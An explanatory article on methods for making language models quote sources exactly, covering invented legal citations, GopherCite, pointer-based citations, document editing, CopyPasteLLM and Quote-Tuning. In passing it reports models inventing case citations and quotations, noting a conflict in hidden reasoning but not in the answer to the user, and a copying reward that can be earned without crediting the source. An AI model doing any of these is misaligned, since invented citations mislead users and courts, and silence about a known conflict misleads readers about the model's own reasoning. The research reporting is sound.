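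Lawyers face the same three questions, and when they quote a judgment they must also ask whether the court used those words. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court penalised lawyers whose filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and quoted from the non-existent judgments. The newsletter post *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that courts had imposed sanctions in more than 2,000 cases by October 2026, but it does not count invented quotations separately. Newer models have not reliably fixed the problem. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its case citations in a test of legal drafting, significantly more than the best earlier versions of ChatGPT. The researchers checked the citations against the legal databases CourtListener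 and Westlaw. Such a check catches invented cases but can miss an invented quotation attributed to a real case, so a lawyer also needs to search the judgment for the quoted words.

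## Letting software insert the quotation

Searching a judgment for the quoted words catches a misquotation after the model has written it. Software can also prevent misquotations by copying the words itself, as Fanar-Sadiq does when it fetches a verse from its database. The same method works for any document that can be stored as text. The model reads the document and chooses a passage, and ordinary code copies the characters.

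### How accurately models retype a passage

A model can retype a passage from a document in its prompt, but models vary widely in how often they get every word right. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, asked models to turn interviews with parents into education plans for children with special needs. The plans had to quote the parents' concerns word for word. Software then searched each transcript for the quotations, ignoring spaces and differences in character encoding.

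| Model | Quotations | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 94.4% |
| Breeze 7B after fine-tuning | 21 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 40.6% |
| Breeze 7B before fine-tuning | 28 | 25.0% |

The instructions did not say that quotations had to be exact, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini may have been tidying up the parents' speech rather than failing to copy it. Punctuation explains only some of the differences, since both models still reached only 59.4% when Chen and Ou ignored it. Most models quoted accurately in the test on heart disease and diabetes, which asked for exact quotations. Breeze, a small model that can run offline in a school, also improved after fine-tuning on 582 examples that usually copied the parent's exact words. These percentages come from only ten interviews, all written by GPT-5.4.

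Whether a very small model copies text correctly can depend on the format of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, gave a model with about a billion parameters a finished answer to repeat to the user. When the answer stood on its own line after a marker, the model copied it exactly all nine times. When the same answer was in quotation marks or in a field of JSON, a common data format, the model never copied it exactly. The model also copied a 232-token answer perfectly but garbled a repetitive 236-token one, changing "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory.

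Jo tested one model, so the same formats may affect other models differently. But the software in this system had the exact answer before the model repeated it, so displaying that text directly would have avoided the copying errors.

### GopherCite and constrained decoding

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early system that used software to keep quotations exact. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The system ran a Google search for each question and put text from the results in the prompt. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a source and a quotation, each between its own markers. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

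Because the claim comes first, the probability of the whole answer splits into two parts, where $q$ is the question and $c$ is the text from the search results:

$$P(\text{claim},\text{evidence}\mid q,c)=P(\text{claim}\mid q,c)\;P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{claim},q,c)$$

The model writes a claim and then finds a passage to support it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the passage may not be why the model made the claim.

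To keep the quotations exact, they used constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens that a model can choose:

1. While the model writes the claim, it can choose any token.
2. When the claim ends, the software allows only tokens that spell out the title of a document in the prompt.
3. When the quotation starts, the software blocks every token that would not begin or continue a passage from the documents. The model can also end the quotation.
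4. After the quotation, the model can choose any token again.

The software blocks a token by removing its score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "thine own bright" in Shakespeare's first sonnet, the only word that continues the passage is "eyes". After brief training, the model got about 75% of its quotations exactly right without the constraint.

Constrained decoding guarantees that the model copies something, but not that it copies useful evidence. Before any training, Gopher with constrained quotations gave satisfactory answers to 20.7% of questions that needed an explanation. Another version, in which Gopher wrote only the claim and software picked the source sentences most similar to it, scored 42.1%. The two versions differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that the untrained model was poor at choosing evidence.

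Constraining the output's format doesn't protect the wording of quotations either. When Chen and Ou forced their model's output into the right structure, 81.0% of its quotations were exact, compared with 87.5% without the constraint. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a larger test, though, the constraint also made four of 55 outputs exceed the length limit.

GopherCite learned to choose better evidence from human preferences. Raters compared pairs of answers, judged whether each one was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and chose the better answer. The researchers used 33,242 of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then used its scores to train GopherCite by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. The table shows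 how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported:

| Version of GopherCite | Factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, trained only on good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of many candidates | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Best of many candidates, declining about 30% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

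Picking from many candidates helped more than reinforcement learning did. On the factual questions, the best version used no reinforcement learning. The system answered "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. Answers written by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions, but those people could not skip the hard ones. Each column covers only about 120 questions, so the scores could be off by six or seven points.

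### Pointing to a passage

GopherCite's model still wrote its quotations token by token. In a pointer system, the model only indicates where a passage is, and software copies it. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature of this kind for the company's Claude models:

1. A developer supplies documents as plain text, PDFs or ready-made blocks, and turns citations on.
2. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. It leaves ready-made blocks as they are, which suits lists and transcripts.
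3. Claude writes an answer and marks the passages that support each part of it, in a standard internal format.
4. Software turns these marks into positions in the document and returns the text at each position along with the answer.

Anthropic's example document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A citation gives the positions of the first character to copy and the first one to leave out, counting from 0. The first sentence and the space after it are 0–20, and the second sentence is 20–36. If Claude writes "the sky is blue" and cites the second sentence, the software attaches "The sky is blue.", with the original capital letter and full stop.

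The positions work only with the same version of the document. If someone changes the opening to "Today, the grass is green", the rest of the text moves by seven characters, and 20–36 now gives "green. The sky i". A system that stores citations should therefore keep a copy of the document too.

The reader sees the copied passage beside the model's own sentence. In a response that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, Claude wrote "The GPT-4 barrier was completely broken", and the software attached characters 288–531 of the source, which begin "I'm relieved that this has changed completely in the past twelve months". A reader can't tell what "this" is from the quotation alone, but can from Claude's sentence.

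Only the passage that the software attaches is certain to match the document. Claude writes any quotations in its own sentences itself, so those could be wrong. Anthropic states in a tutorial that citations never point outside the supplied documents, and that the feature outperformed prompting for citations in the company's own tests. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for every value Claude extracts, and a prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few or none. The feature also can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text.

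### Matching a quotation after writing

Software can also search the source for a quotation after the model has written it. If the model writes "The sky was blue", an exact search of Anthropic's example document finds nothing, but a looser search finds "The sky is blue". The software can then replace the model's version with the source's wording.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a nine-step search of this kind for computer code. The software first looks for an exact match, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and then tries progressively looser rules. When it finds a match, it uses the file's own text instead of the model's version.

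Matching works with any model and needs no special output format, but loose matching rules are risky for quotations. One of the nine steps looks for a passage with the same first and last lines. If several passages qualify, it requires a similarity of only 0.3 for the text in between, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a rule could replace a misquoted paragraph with one that makes a different point, just as a misquoted verse of the Qur'an can turn into a different verse. It is safer for the software to correct only spacing and punctuation and, when the words differ, to remove the quotation marks or ask the model to try again.

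When a sentence appears twice in a document, a position supplied by the model identifies which one to quote, but a search for text the model has retyped can't. However, if the position is wrong, the software will quote the wrong sentence accurately. If the model retypes a sentence incorrectly, the search will find no exact match, so the software can detect the error.

### Editing a document without retyping it

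When a model edits a document, it usually has to reproduce most of the text unchanged, as it would a long quotation. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) found that 74–98% of the tokens in edited text and code, depending on the collection, belonged to lines that could be copied unchanged from the original. A model that retypes the whole file can introduce errors anywhere in those lines.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage repeated editing causes. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and subtitles, and asked for a change and then its reversal, so a perfect model would recover the original. In one task, the model split a ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merged the files back in date order. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%,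 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, an average loss of about a quarter. The average loss for all 19 models was about half.

The scores measure meaning, so they don't show that a quarter of the words changed. For example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The scores may therefore not reflect changes that matter in a quotation.

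About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips in which the score fell by 10 points or more. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder to notice. GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents, finishing with 91.4% on those of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test and may well do better, given that OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

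Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, and final scores fell by an average of 6 points. This is weak evidence against targeted editing, because the models wrote out files more often than they changed them with code. Many of the tasks also required reorganising the whole document, which leaves little text in place.

In a targeted edit, the model sends software the old text and its replacement, as the blog post *better models worse tools* illustrates. The software finds the old text in the file and replaces it, leaving everything else unchanged. The model still has to retype the old text, but a mistake there usually makes the search fail, so the model gets an error message and the file stays unchanged.

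The search can also fail over trivial differences. *SWE-Edit* (2026) notes that find-and-replace breaks when the spacing doesn't match, although rewriting a long file in full is inefficient and error-prone. Another problem is that the old text may appear in several places. When Liu converted known edits into search-and-replace instructions, only 81–94% of the instructions reproduced the intended result.

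Liu's alternative is a pointer system for editing. The model writes a short program whose instructions either copy a range of lines from the original or insert new text, and software assembles the result. With the right line numbers, the system reproduced all 482 test edits exactly. When Liu randomly moved the ends of the ranges by up to one line, only 15.48% were exact. This is a serious weakness, since *SWE-Tester* (2026) reports that language models often struggle with precise line numbers. In a first attempt at training, a small model that wrote these programs got only 12–17% of unseen Python repairs exactly right.

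Studies disagree about how much time and money targeted edits save. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports savings of over 30% on long code, with no loss of accuracy, when a model can choose between a targeted format and a full rewrite. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found little difference between search-and-replace and whole-file rewriting on the Aider coding benchmark. For search-and-replace, the model had to write the old code as well as the new, often with extra lines to show which of several similar passages to change. Targeted edits therefore save most when the file is long and the change is small.

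They also make changes easier to review. *PAFT* (2026) uses the term "over-editing" for unnecessary rewriting of code that already works. In one of its examples, the repair only requires changing "break" to "continue", but another version restructures the whole loop. Even if both versions work, a reviewer has to check much more code in the second.

A small edit can damage other parts of a document. *DocOps* (2026) describes "destructive editing", in which an agent makes the requested change but breaks formulas, styles or headings. *PatchWrite* (2026) reduces this risk by editing one line of a manuscript at a time and keeping each change only if the document still compiles. In one test, all the accepted changes passed the automatic checks, and 84.9% also passed a strict check that they had fixed the fault.

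### Exact words from the wrong passage

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system that answers questions only with passages copied from research papers. The system splits more than 114,000 papers into chunks of up to 5,000 characters and retrieves the most relevant chunks for each question. A small model then marks the useful words in each chunk. Software drops very short fragments, joins those that are almost touching, and returns the result.

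The software copies faithfully from its stored text, although some formulas went missing when it converted the PDFs. Choosing what to copy is much harder. The researchers marked the relevant words in 100 chunks by hand and compared several models' selections with their own. About 65% of the words the best model selected were ones the researchers had marked, but it found only 45% of the marked words. A query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection retrieved a chunk that doesn't mention downsampling. The best model correctly selected nothing, but four others chose irrelevant text, such as a table of dataset sizes.

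Some of these differences reflect reasonable disagreement. For one query about parsing, the researchers kept a single 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character chunk but most of another. They concede that only a specialist in parsing could judge such cases reliably.

Exact quotations can also mislead out of context, and GopherCite's training had no good way to discourage this. Its raters and reward model were shown the quotation and the title but not the rest of the document. One example that Menick and colleagues wrote for the model uses an ellipsis to join the subject of one sentence, "The balance sheet", to the end of a later one. This join is fair because the later sentence is also about the balance sheet, but software that checks only the fragments would accept an unfair join too. A pointer system makes the context easier to check because the software records where the passage came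 from and can show the sentences around it.

Finally, the source may be wrong, or the model may take a joke or a story literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. That was about the same as the 21.2% for the original Gopher, which gave no quotations.

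Requiring a quotation can even favour a false answer. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there may be nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Menick and colleagues point out that proving no U.S. president was an AI researcher would mean listing every president's occupations. For questions like these, a system should be able to answer in its own words and say that it has no direct quotation.

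## CopyPasteLLM, trained to copy from supplied documents

Training makes CopyPasteLLM more likely to reuse the wording of the documents in its prompt. It writes every word itself, without the software that GopherCite needed to keep its quotations exact. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) built three versions from small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wanted to stop a model's memory from overriding the supplied document, for example when a patient asks about a rare disease.

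Long and colleagues argue that copied text is its own evidence and needs no separate citation. But the prompts used to create the training examples ask for the document's exact wording without asking for quotation marks, so a reader would have to search the document to find out which words were copied.

### Copy coverage and copy density

Two numbers describe how much an answer copies. Software goes through the answer from left to right and, at each point, looks for the longest run of tokens that also appears in the document. Copy coverage, $\kappa$, is the share of the answer's tokens that belong to such runs. Copy density, $\delta$, squares the length of each run first, so long runs count for more:

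$$\kappa=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|,\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

Here $|A|$ is the length of the answer and $|f|$ is the length of a copied run. Suppose a 20-token answer contains copied runs of 8, 5 and 1 tokens. Its coverage is 14/20, or 0.70, and its density is (64 + 25 + 1)/20, or 4.5. If the 14 copied tokens are instead scattered one by one, coverage is still 0.70, but density falls to 0.70.

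Coverage alone is a poor measure of copying, because common words such as "the" appear in almost any document. When Llama-3-8B was only told to stick to the document, its typical answer had a coverage of 0.55 and a density of 2.7. The CopyPasteLLM version scored 0.84 and 10.5. CoCoLex, a rival method that steers the model towards copying as it writes, reached 0.99 and 50. Long and colleagues call this "blind copying" because CoCoLex often reproduced the text without answering the question.

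### A correlation across six models

The project began with RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators marked every hallucination, meaning words that the supplied document does not support. Long and colleagues compared six models' answers to the same 839 questions and found that hallucination was less common in the models that copied more.

This doesn't show that copying prevents hallucination. The six models differ in size and training, and whatever made one of them hallucinate less may also have made it copy more. The two measurements also overlap, because invented words seldom appear in the document and so lower coverage. A better test would change only how much a single model copies, and the next experiment comes closer to that.

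### Three ways to write a high-copying answer

Long and colleagues prompted four models to produce answers that copy heavily, using three methods:

1. The model picks out the relevant sentences, software checks them against the document, and the model puts them in order.
2. The model does the same but adds links of up to 15 words between the sentences.
3. One copy of the model writes an answer and another reviews it, for up to five rounds, until the answer reaches a target score for copying.

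The third method requires an answer to score at least 0.99. The score is $0.6\kappa$ plus a density bonus of at most 0.4, so even with the full bonus, more than 98% of the answer's tokens must appear in the document.

The table gives DeepSeek-V3's averages over three datasets. Two automatic checkers scored faithfulness to the document. Another language model compared answers in pairs, and the results were converted into a rating of the kind used in chess. A higher rating means fewer hallucinations. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, an older model, so a lower figure usually means more fluent prose.

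| How DeepSeek-V3 answered | Faithfulness | Rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own words, from the document only | 71.9 | 1,477 | 42.6 |
| In its own words, with citations | 74.6 | 1,477 | 31.3 |
| Reordered sentences | 91.0 | 1,573 | 40.3 |
| Sentences with short links | 80.5 | 1,390 | 32.8 |
| Writer and reviewer | 88.9 | 1,583 | 26.1 |

The faithfulness scores favour copying almost by design, because a checker that compares an answer with a document will nearly always pass a sentence copied from it. The ratings are more informative. Answers that joined copied passages with short linking phrases copied far more than ordinary answers, yet they had the worst rating, and two of the other three models also did worse with links than with a plain instruction to use the document. The words a model writes between copied passages therefore matter more than how much it copies. Even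 a short phrase such as "as a result" can connect two facts that the document doesn't connect.

The loss of fluency depended on the model. With the small Mistral-7B, perplexity was 47 for reordered sentences and 53 for linked ones, compared with 19 to 27 for ordinary answers. Reordering can also separate a phrase such as "these uses" from what it refers to, as in the lithium quotation. The writer and reviewer avoided most of the awkwardness because they could rework the whole answer.

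### From answers to training pairs

These answers became the raw material for DPO, the method of training on preferred and rejected texts:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes six answers to each question: the three copying kinds, two ordinary answers based on the document, and one without the document.
2. Software discards answers that score too low on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
3. A language model compares the remaining answers in pairs, looking for altered details and false connections, and the best-rated answer becomes the preferred text.
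4. Where the dataset has an answer key, software adds the correct answer to the end of the preferred text and wrong answers to the other copying texts.
5. The model trains on the preferred text paired with each of the others.

Long and colleagues needed only 365 questions to train CopyPasteLLM, about a fiftieth of the 18,000 examples used to train the strongest competing method. Each question yields about five training pairs, so the model trains on roughly 1,800 pairs.

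The fourth step was essential. Without the added answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Training on ordinary answers instead of the copying texts also lowered accuracy, so copying contributed to the results but doesn't fully explain them.

### Results

The main test was *FaithEval*, a benchmark that measures whether models stick to a supplied text. Long and colleagues used its 1,000 science questions with documents that contradict accepted facts and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the document.

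| Base model | CopyPasteLLM | Best rival | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 80.2% | Context-DPO |
| Mistral-7B | 89.3% | 77.1% | Context-DPO |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 68.1% | CoCoLex |

The gap is widest for Llama-3.1-8B partly because the comparison there included no other trained model. CopyPasteLLM also had an advantage in all three rows because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the model had still been trained on documents of the same kind.

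On ConFiQA, a benchmark from *Context-DPO* (2024), Context-DPO had the advantage because it was trained on the benchmark and CopyPasteLLM was not. With Llama-3-8B, Context-DPO scored between 88% and 92% on the benchmark's three parts, and CopyPasteLLM scored between 81% and 87%. CopyPasteLLM still beat every other method that had not trained on ConFiQA. This is better evidence that its training carries over to new material than the FaithEval result is.

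These accuracy scores don't measure copying, because the model had to reply with a single letter. When the Llama-3-8B models wrote out their reasoning on FaithEval, the expected answer appeared word for word in 37.2% of CopyPasteLLM's responses and 36.7% of Context-DPO's. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 41.8% and 33.8%. Exact matching penalizes long answers, but CopyPasteLLM's lead was smaller in both cases than in the single-letter test.

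The method also improved accuracy when the documents were true, from an average of 90.3% to 95.7% across two benchmarks. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on questions that required several steps, from 71.2% to 91.9%. On a set of biomedical questions, the benefit depended on how clear the evidence was. Llama-3-8B improved from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where experts had easily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on those where they had to negotiate. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse on the negotiated questions. An ambiguous abstract may contain no sentence that settles the question, which would leave the model with nothing useful to copy.

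### Less reliance on memory

To find out what the training had changed, Long and colleagues ran each question with and without its document and looked at the model's most likely tokens at every step. They counted a token as coming from the document if it appeared there, and as coming from memory if it appeared in the answer written without the document.

After training, document tokens scored higher and peaked earlier in the answer, while memory tokens scored lower. The model's internal representations of document tokens hardly changed, but those of memory tokens changed considerably. Long and colleagues infer that training mainly lowers the model's confidence in what it remembers and does little to improve its reading.

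That is a reasonable reading of the plots, but they are only indirect evidence, because a word in the document may also be one the model would have produced from its training anyway. In the earlier work on factual recall, researchers tested cause more directly by strengthening or weakening single attention heads and watching the answers change.

### When the document is false

In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that the answer was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread. CopyPasteLLM's best-known scores, on FaithEval, measure the same behaviour. According to *aiXamine* (2025), one of the false claims in FaithEval is that wood is magnetic. A model that scores 92.8% has followed the false document on 92.8% of the questions.

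ConFiQA's documents are more subtly false. Its developers generated accurate passages, then replaced the name that answers the question with a wrong one, leaving the surrounding details accurate. They call an answer that follows the altered passage "faithful" and one that keeps the true name "stubborn".

The answer key has the same effect on CopyPasteLLM's training. For a FaithEval question, software adds the document's false answer to the preferred text as the "correct" one, and may add the true answer to a rejected text as a "wrong" one. The model that ranked the candidates was also instructed to assume that the document was absolutely correct.

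False documents are useful in tests because when a document agrees with the model's memory, nobody can tell which one the model used. *HalluLens* (2025) describes FaithEval as a test of consistency with the document, not of factual accuracy. Users also want the model to follow the document when they ask what a contract says, or when a company's new price list contradicts an old one in the model's training data. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same conflicting text can help or harm a model's performance, depending on whether the task calls for the document or for general knowledge.

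But models may not need special training to follow a document on request. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models told to answer only from a false document followed it 95% to 99% of the time. On FaithEval's false documents, by contrast, GPT-4o scored only 47.5%, well below several much smaller models. Long and colleagues attribute such results to stronger models relying on memory, but some of the answers counted as errors are true statements about the world.

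The danger of copying from an unreliable document is clearest in medicine, the field that Long and colleagues use to motivate their work. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", which several models accepted as ordinary advice. Discharge notes fooled the models more often than social media posts did, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). A model trained to copy would probably repeat the advice about milk in the note's own confident wording. Long and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend human oversight.

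### Judging a source before deferring to it

A model has to determine whether a document answers the question before it can judge whether the document is true. CopyPasteLLM's design assumes that the document does answer the question. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on pairs of documents, one with the key information and one without it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of CopyPasteLLM's base models, answered 49% of the questions whose document lacked the information and declined only 9% of the answerable ones. Training on more answerable questions made the bias toward answering worse, while training on more unanswerable ones made models decline too often.

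If the document does give an answer, the model needs estimates of how reliable its own memory is on that point and how often documents in this setting are right. Pham Van and Tran show why no fixed rule can replace these estimates. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining to answer scores 0. A model that always follows the document averages 0.8 points when 90% of documents are right and −0.5 when 25% are. A model that always answers from memory gains nothing from the documents that are right.

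The size of the disagreement between a document and the model's memory is also a poor guide to which one is right. One method, AdaCAD, gives the document more weight the further it moves the model's predictions. In Pham Van and Tran's tests with false documents, that weight was nearly the same whether Llama-3.1-8B's memory was right (0.375 on average) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly without a document, false documents led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with an ordinary prompt.

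Their own system has the model write down relevant facts from memory six times, and facts that recur earn more confidence. A small classifier then estimates the probability $P$ that each candidate answer is right. For answers that come from the document, the system adjusts the odds according to $\pi$, the share of documents that the user expects to be right:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'}=\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

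A quarter of the documents in the classifier's training data were fully intact, so $\pi_0$ is 0.25. The system uses an answer only if its probability is more than one half, so it rejects an answer to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.4. For a well-kept archive where the user expects three quarters of the documents to be intact, the odds for that answer rise ninefold, from 2/3 to 6. Its probability is then 0.86, so the system uses it.

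On the researchers' own benchmark, the system scored 45.3 points out of 100 with a Qwen model, and the best existing method scored 29.4. The system used the true share of intact documents, which a real user would have to estimate. An outside test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts was much harder. The Llama version scored −29.1 on it, better than most rivals but still wrong more often than right, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model's memory was usually wrong, the system did worse than an ordinary prompt. A model can recognize a false source only if it has some knowledge of the subject, so training it to discount its memory on every subject is risky.

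Where the model knows little, it can consider who published the document. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, with invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. But showing a social media claim twice reversed the preference, even when both copies came from one account. A prompt warning against repetition mostly did not prevent this. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

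Developers can also make the search step favor certain publishers, as *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does by lowering the rank of documents from less reliable types of source. This works only if the system can identify each document's source type. Asking a model to assess its documents first seems to help little. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 85.03% to 85.19%.

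Comparing documents with one another is more promising, provided that the system doesn't just count repetitions. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system that scores each source only on claims drawn from the other sources, so a source's own content doesn't determine which claims it is judged on. A source gains credit when it agrees with others about the same claim and loses credit for agreement that would occur between unrelated claims. The system then drops low-scoring sources before writing a summary. In the paper's example, three pages warn of a severe storm in Paris and two promote an outdoor amusement park. The method assumes that sources make their errors independently, so it could fail if the three pages had all copied one mistaken forecast.

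### Telling the reader about a conflict

A model that can't decide between a document and its memory can still point out that they disagree. Luo, Rath and colleagues (*Choosing a Side is not Enough*, 2026) gave five recent models false documents on questions that all five could reliably answer without them. Except on FaithEval, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. The models resisted FaithEval's claims most often, probably because statements like "wood is magnetic" are so obviously false. High scores on FaithEval may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles the plausible errors that do most harm in practice.

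Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in their explanations to the user. A model was much more likely to keep the correct answer when its explanation mentioned the conflict.

A model can copy a sentence and still warn the reader about it. When summarising the discharge note, it could quote the sentence about cold milk, attribute it to the note and add that the advice looks unsafe and needs checking with a doctor. CopyPasteLLM's training did not reward such warnings, because the ranking model had to treat every document as correct. Preference training could reward them, though. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) uses a form of DPO to teach models to weigh a document against their own confidence, and tests them with both correct and incorrect documents.

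## Quote-Tuning, trained to quote from memory

CopyPasteLLM can copy only from a document in its prompt. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy from memory. Their method, Quote-Tuning, rewards a model for reusing Wikipedia's exact wording. They argue that text copied from a reliable source needs no further checking, so more copying leaves the reader less to verify. The method makes models copy much more and answer somewhat more truthfully. But the reward counts only copied text, so a model can earn it without using quotation marks or crediting Wikipedia.

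### Counting copied text

The reward is the QUIP-Score, which Weller, Marone and colleagues introduced in *According to* (2023). It is the share of an answer's 25-character strings that occur somewhere in a trusted collection of text:

$$\mathrm{QUIP}_C(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i\in C]$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $C$ is the collection and $N$ is the number of 25-character strings in the answer. The term in the sum is 1 if the string $s_i$ occurs in the collection and 0 if it doesn't. A new string starts at every character, including spaces, so "the award a record six ti" overlaps the next string, "he award a record six tim".

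A 100-character answer has 76 such strings. If it contains a single run of 60 characters copied from Wikipedia, 36 of the strings fit inside that run, and the score is 36/76, or 47%. If the 60 copied characters are split into three separate runs of 20, no string fits inside any of them, and the score is zero.

Twenty-five characters is about five English words, so some matches can be coincidences. Weller and colleagues found that Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% on average against Wikipedia, but documents drawn at random from the Pile, a large collection of training text, scored 17%. The score can also miss copying, because one changed capital letter or extra space prevents every string that contains it from matching.

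In a sample of answers to factual questions, those with higher scores contained fewer hallucinations. The rate was 20–22% among answers that scored below 50%, and 6% among those above 75%. Each score range had only 50 answers, and copying may not be the cause, because scores were also higher on popular subjects, which models tend to know better.

### A fast test for matches

Training requires scoring hundreds of thousands of answers, so each string lookup must be fast. Quote-Tuning uses a Bloom filter, which *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) adapted for checking what a training collection contains.

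The filter starts as a long row of zeros. The software runs each string in the collection through several hash functions (formulas that turn text into seemingly random numbers), which give positions in the row, and changes those positions to 1. To test a string from an answer, the software calculates its positions in the same way. If any position is still 0, the string is not in the collection. If all are 1, the string is almost certainly there, although other strings may have set the same positions by coincidence.

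Marone and Van Durme built a 27-gigabyte filter for the Pile, about 3% of the size of the text. It used strings of 50 characters and gave a false match about once in 1,000 tests. Checking a document took 0.015 seconds, compared with 11.28 seconds for an equally accurate search engine. At those speeds, checking the 640,000 answers that Quote-Tuning scores in its main experiment would take under three hours with the filter and about 12 weeks with the search engine.

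The filter saves space by storing no text, so it can't show which page a match came from. A short match may not point to a single page anyway. In a large sample of the Pile, 7.5% of 25-character strings appeared elsewhere in the sample.

### Asking a model to quote

The simplest way to raise the score is to ask the model to draw on a particular source. Weller and colleagues added instructions to their prompts, such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8% to 37.0%. Asking for information from Reddit instead lowered it to 26.5%. The effect was larger on questions about U.S. tax law, where asking ChatGPT to rely on the tax code raised its score against that code from 4.4% to 13.3%.

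Accuracy changed little in most cases, and text that matches Wikipedia can still be wrong. When a small open model was asked to complete Smokey Bear's "only you can" slogan, which is about preventing forest fires, it answered "Only you can see me" without the instruction and "Only you can remember" with it.

### How Quote-Tuning works

Quote-Tuning builds the preference into the model, so the user doesn't have to ask:

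1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions.
2. Software calculates every answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia.
3. For each question, the software looks for two answers whose scores differ by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. The higher-scoring answer becomes the preferred text and the other the rejected one. If several pairs qualify, the software keeps the one with the highest average score.
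4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

In one example, the question is whether *Jeopardy!* or *Wheel of Fortune* is older. Both answers correctly give *Jeopardy!*. The preferred answer scores 31.4% and names Merv Griffin as the creator of both shows. The rejected one scores 2.0% and credits *Wheel of Fortune* to Griffin and someone named Roy Leonard. The software prefers the first answer only because more of its wording appears in Wikipedia, and doesn't check who created the show.

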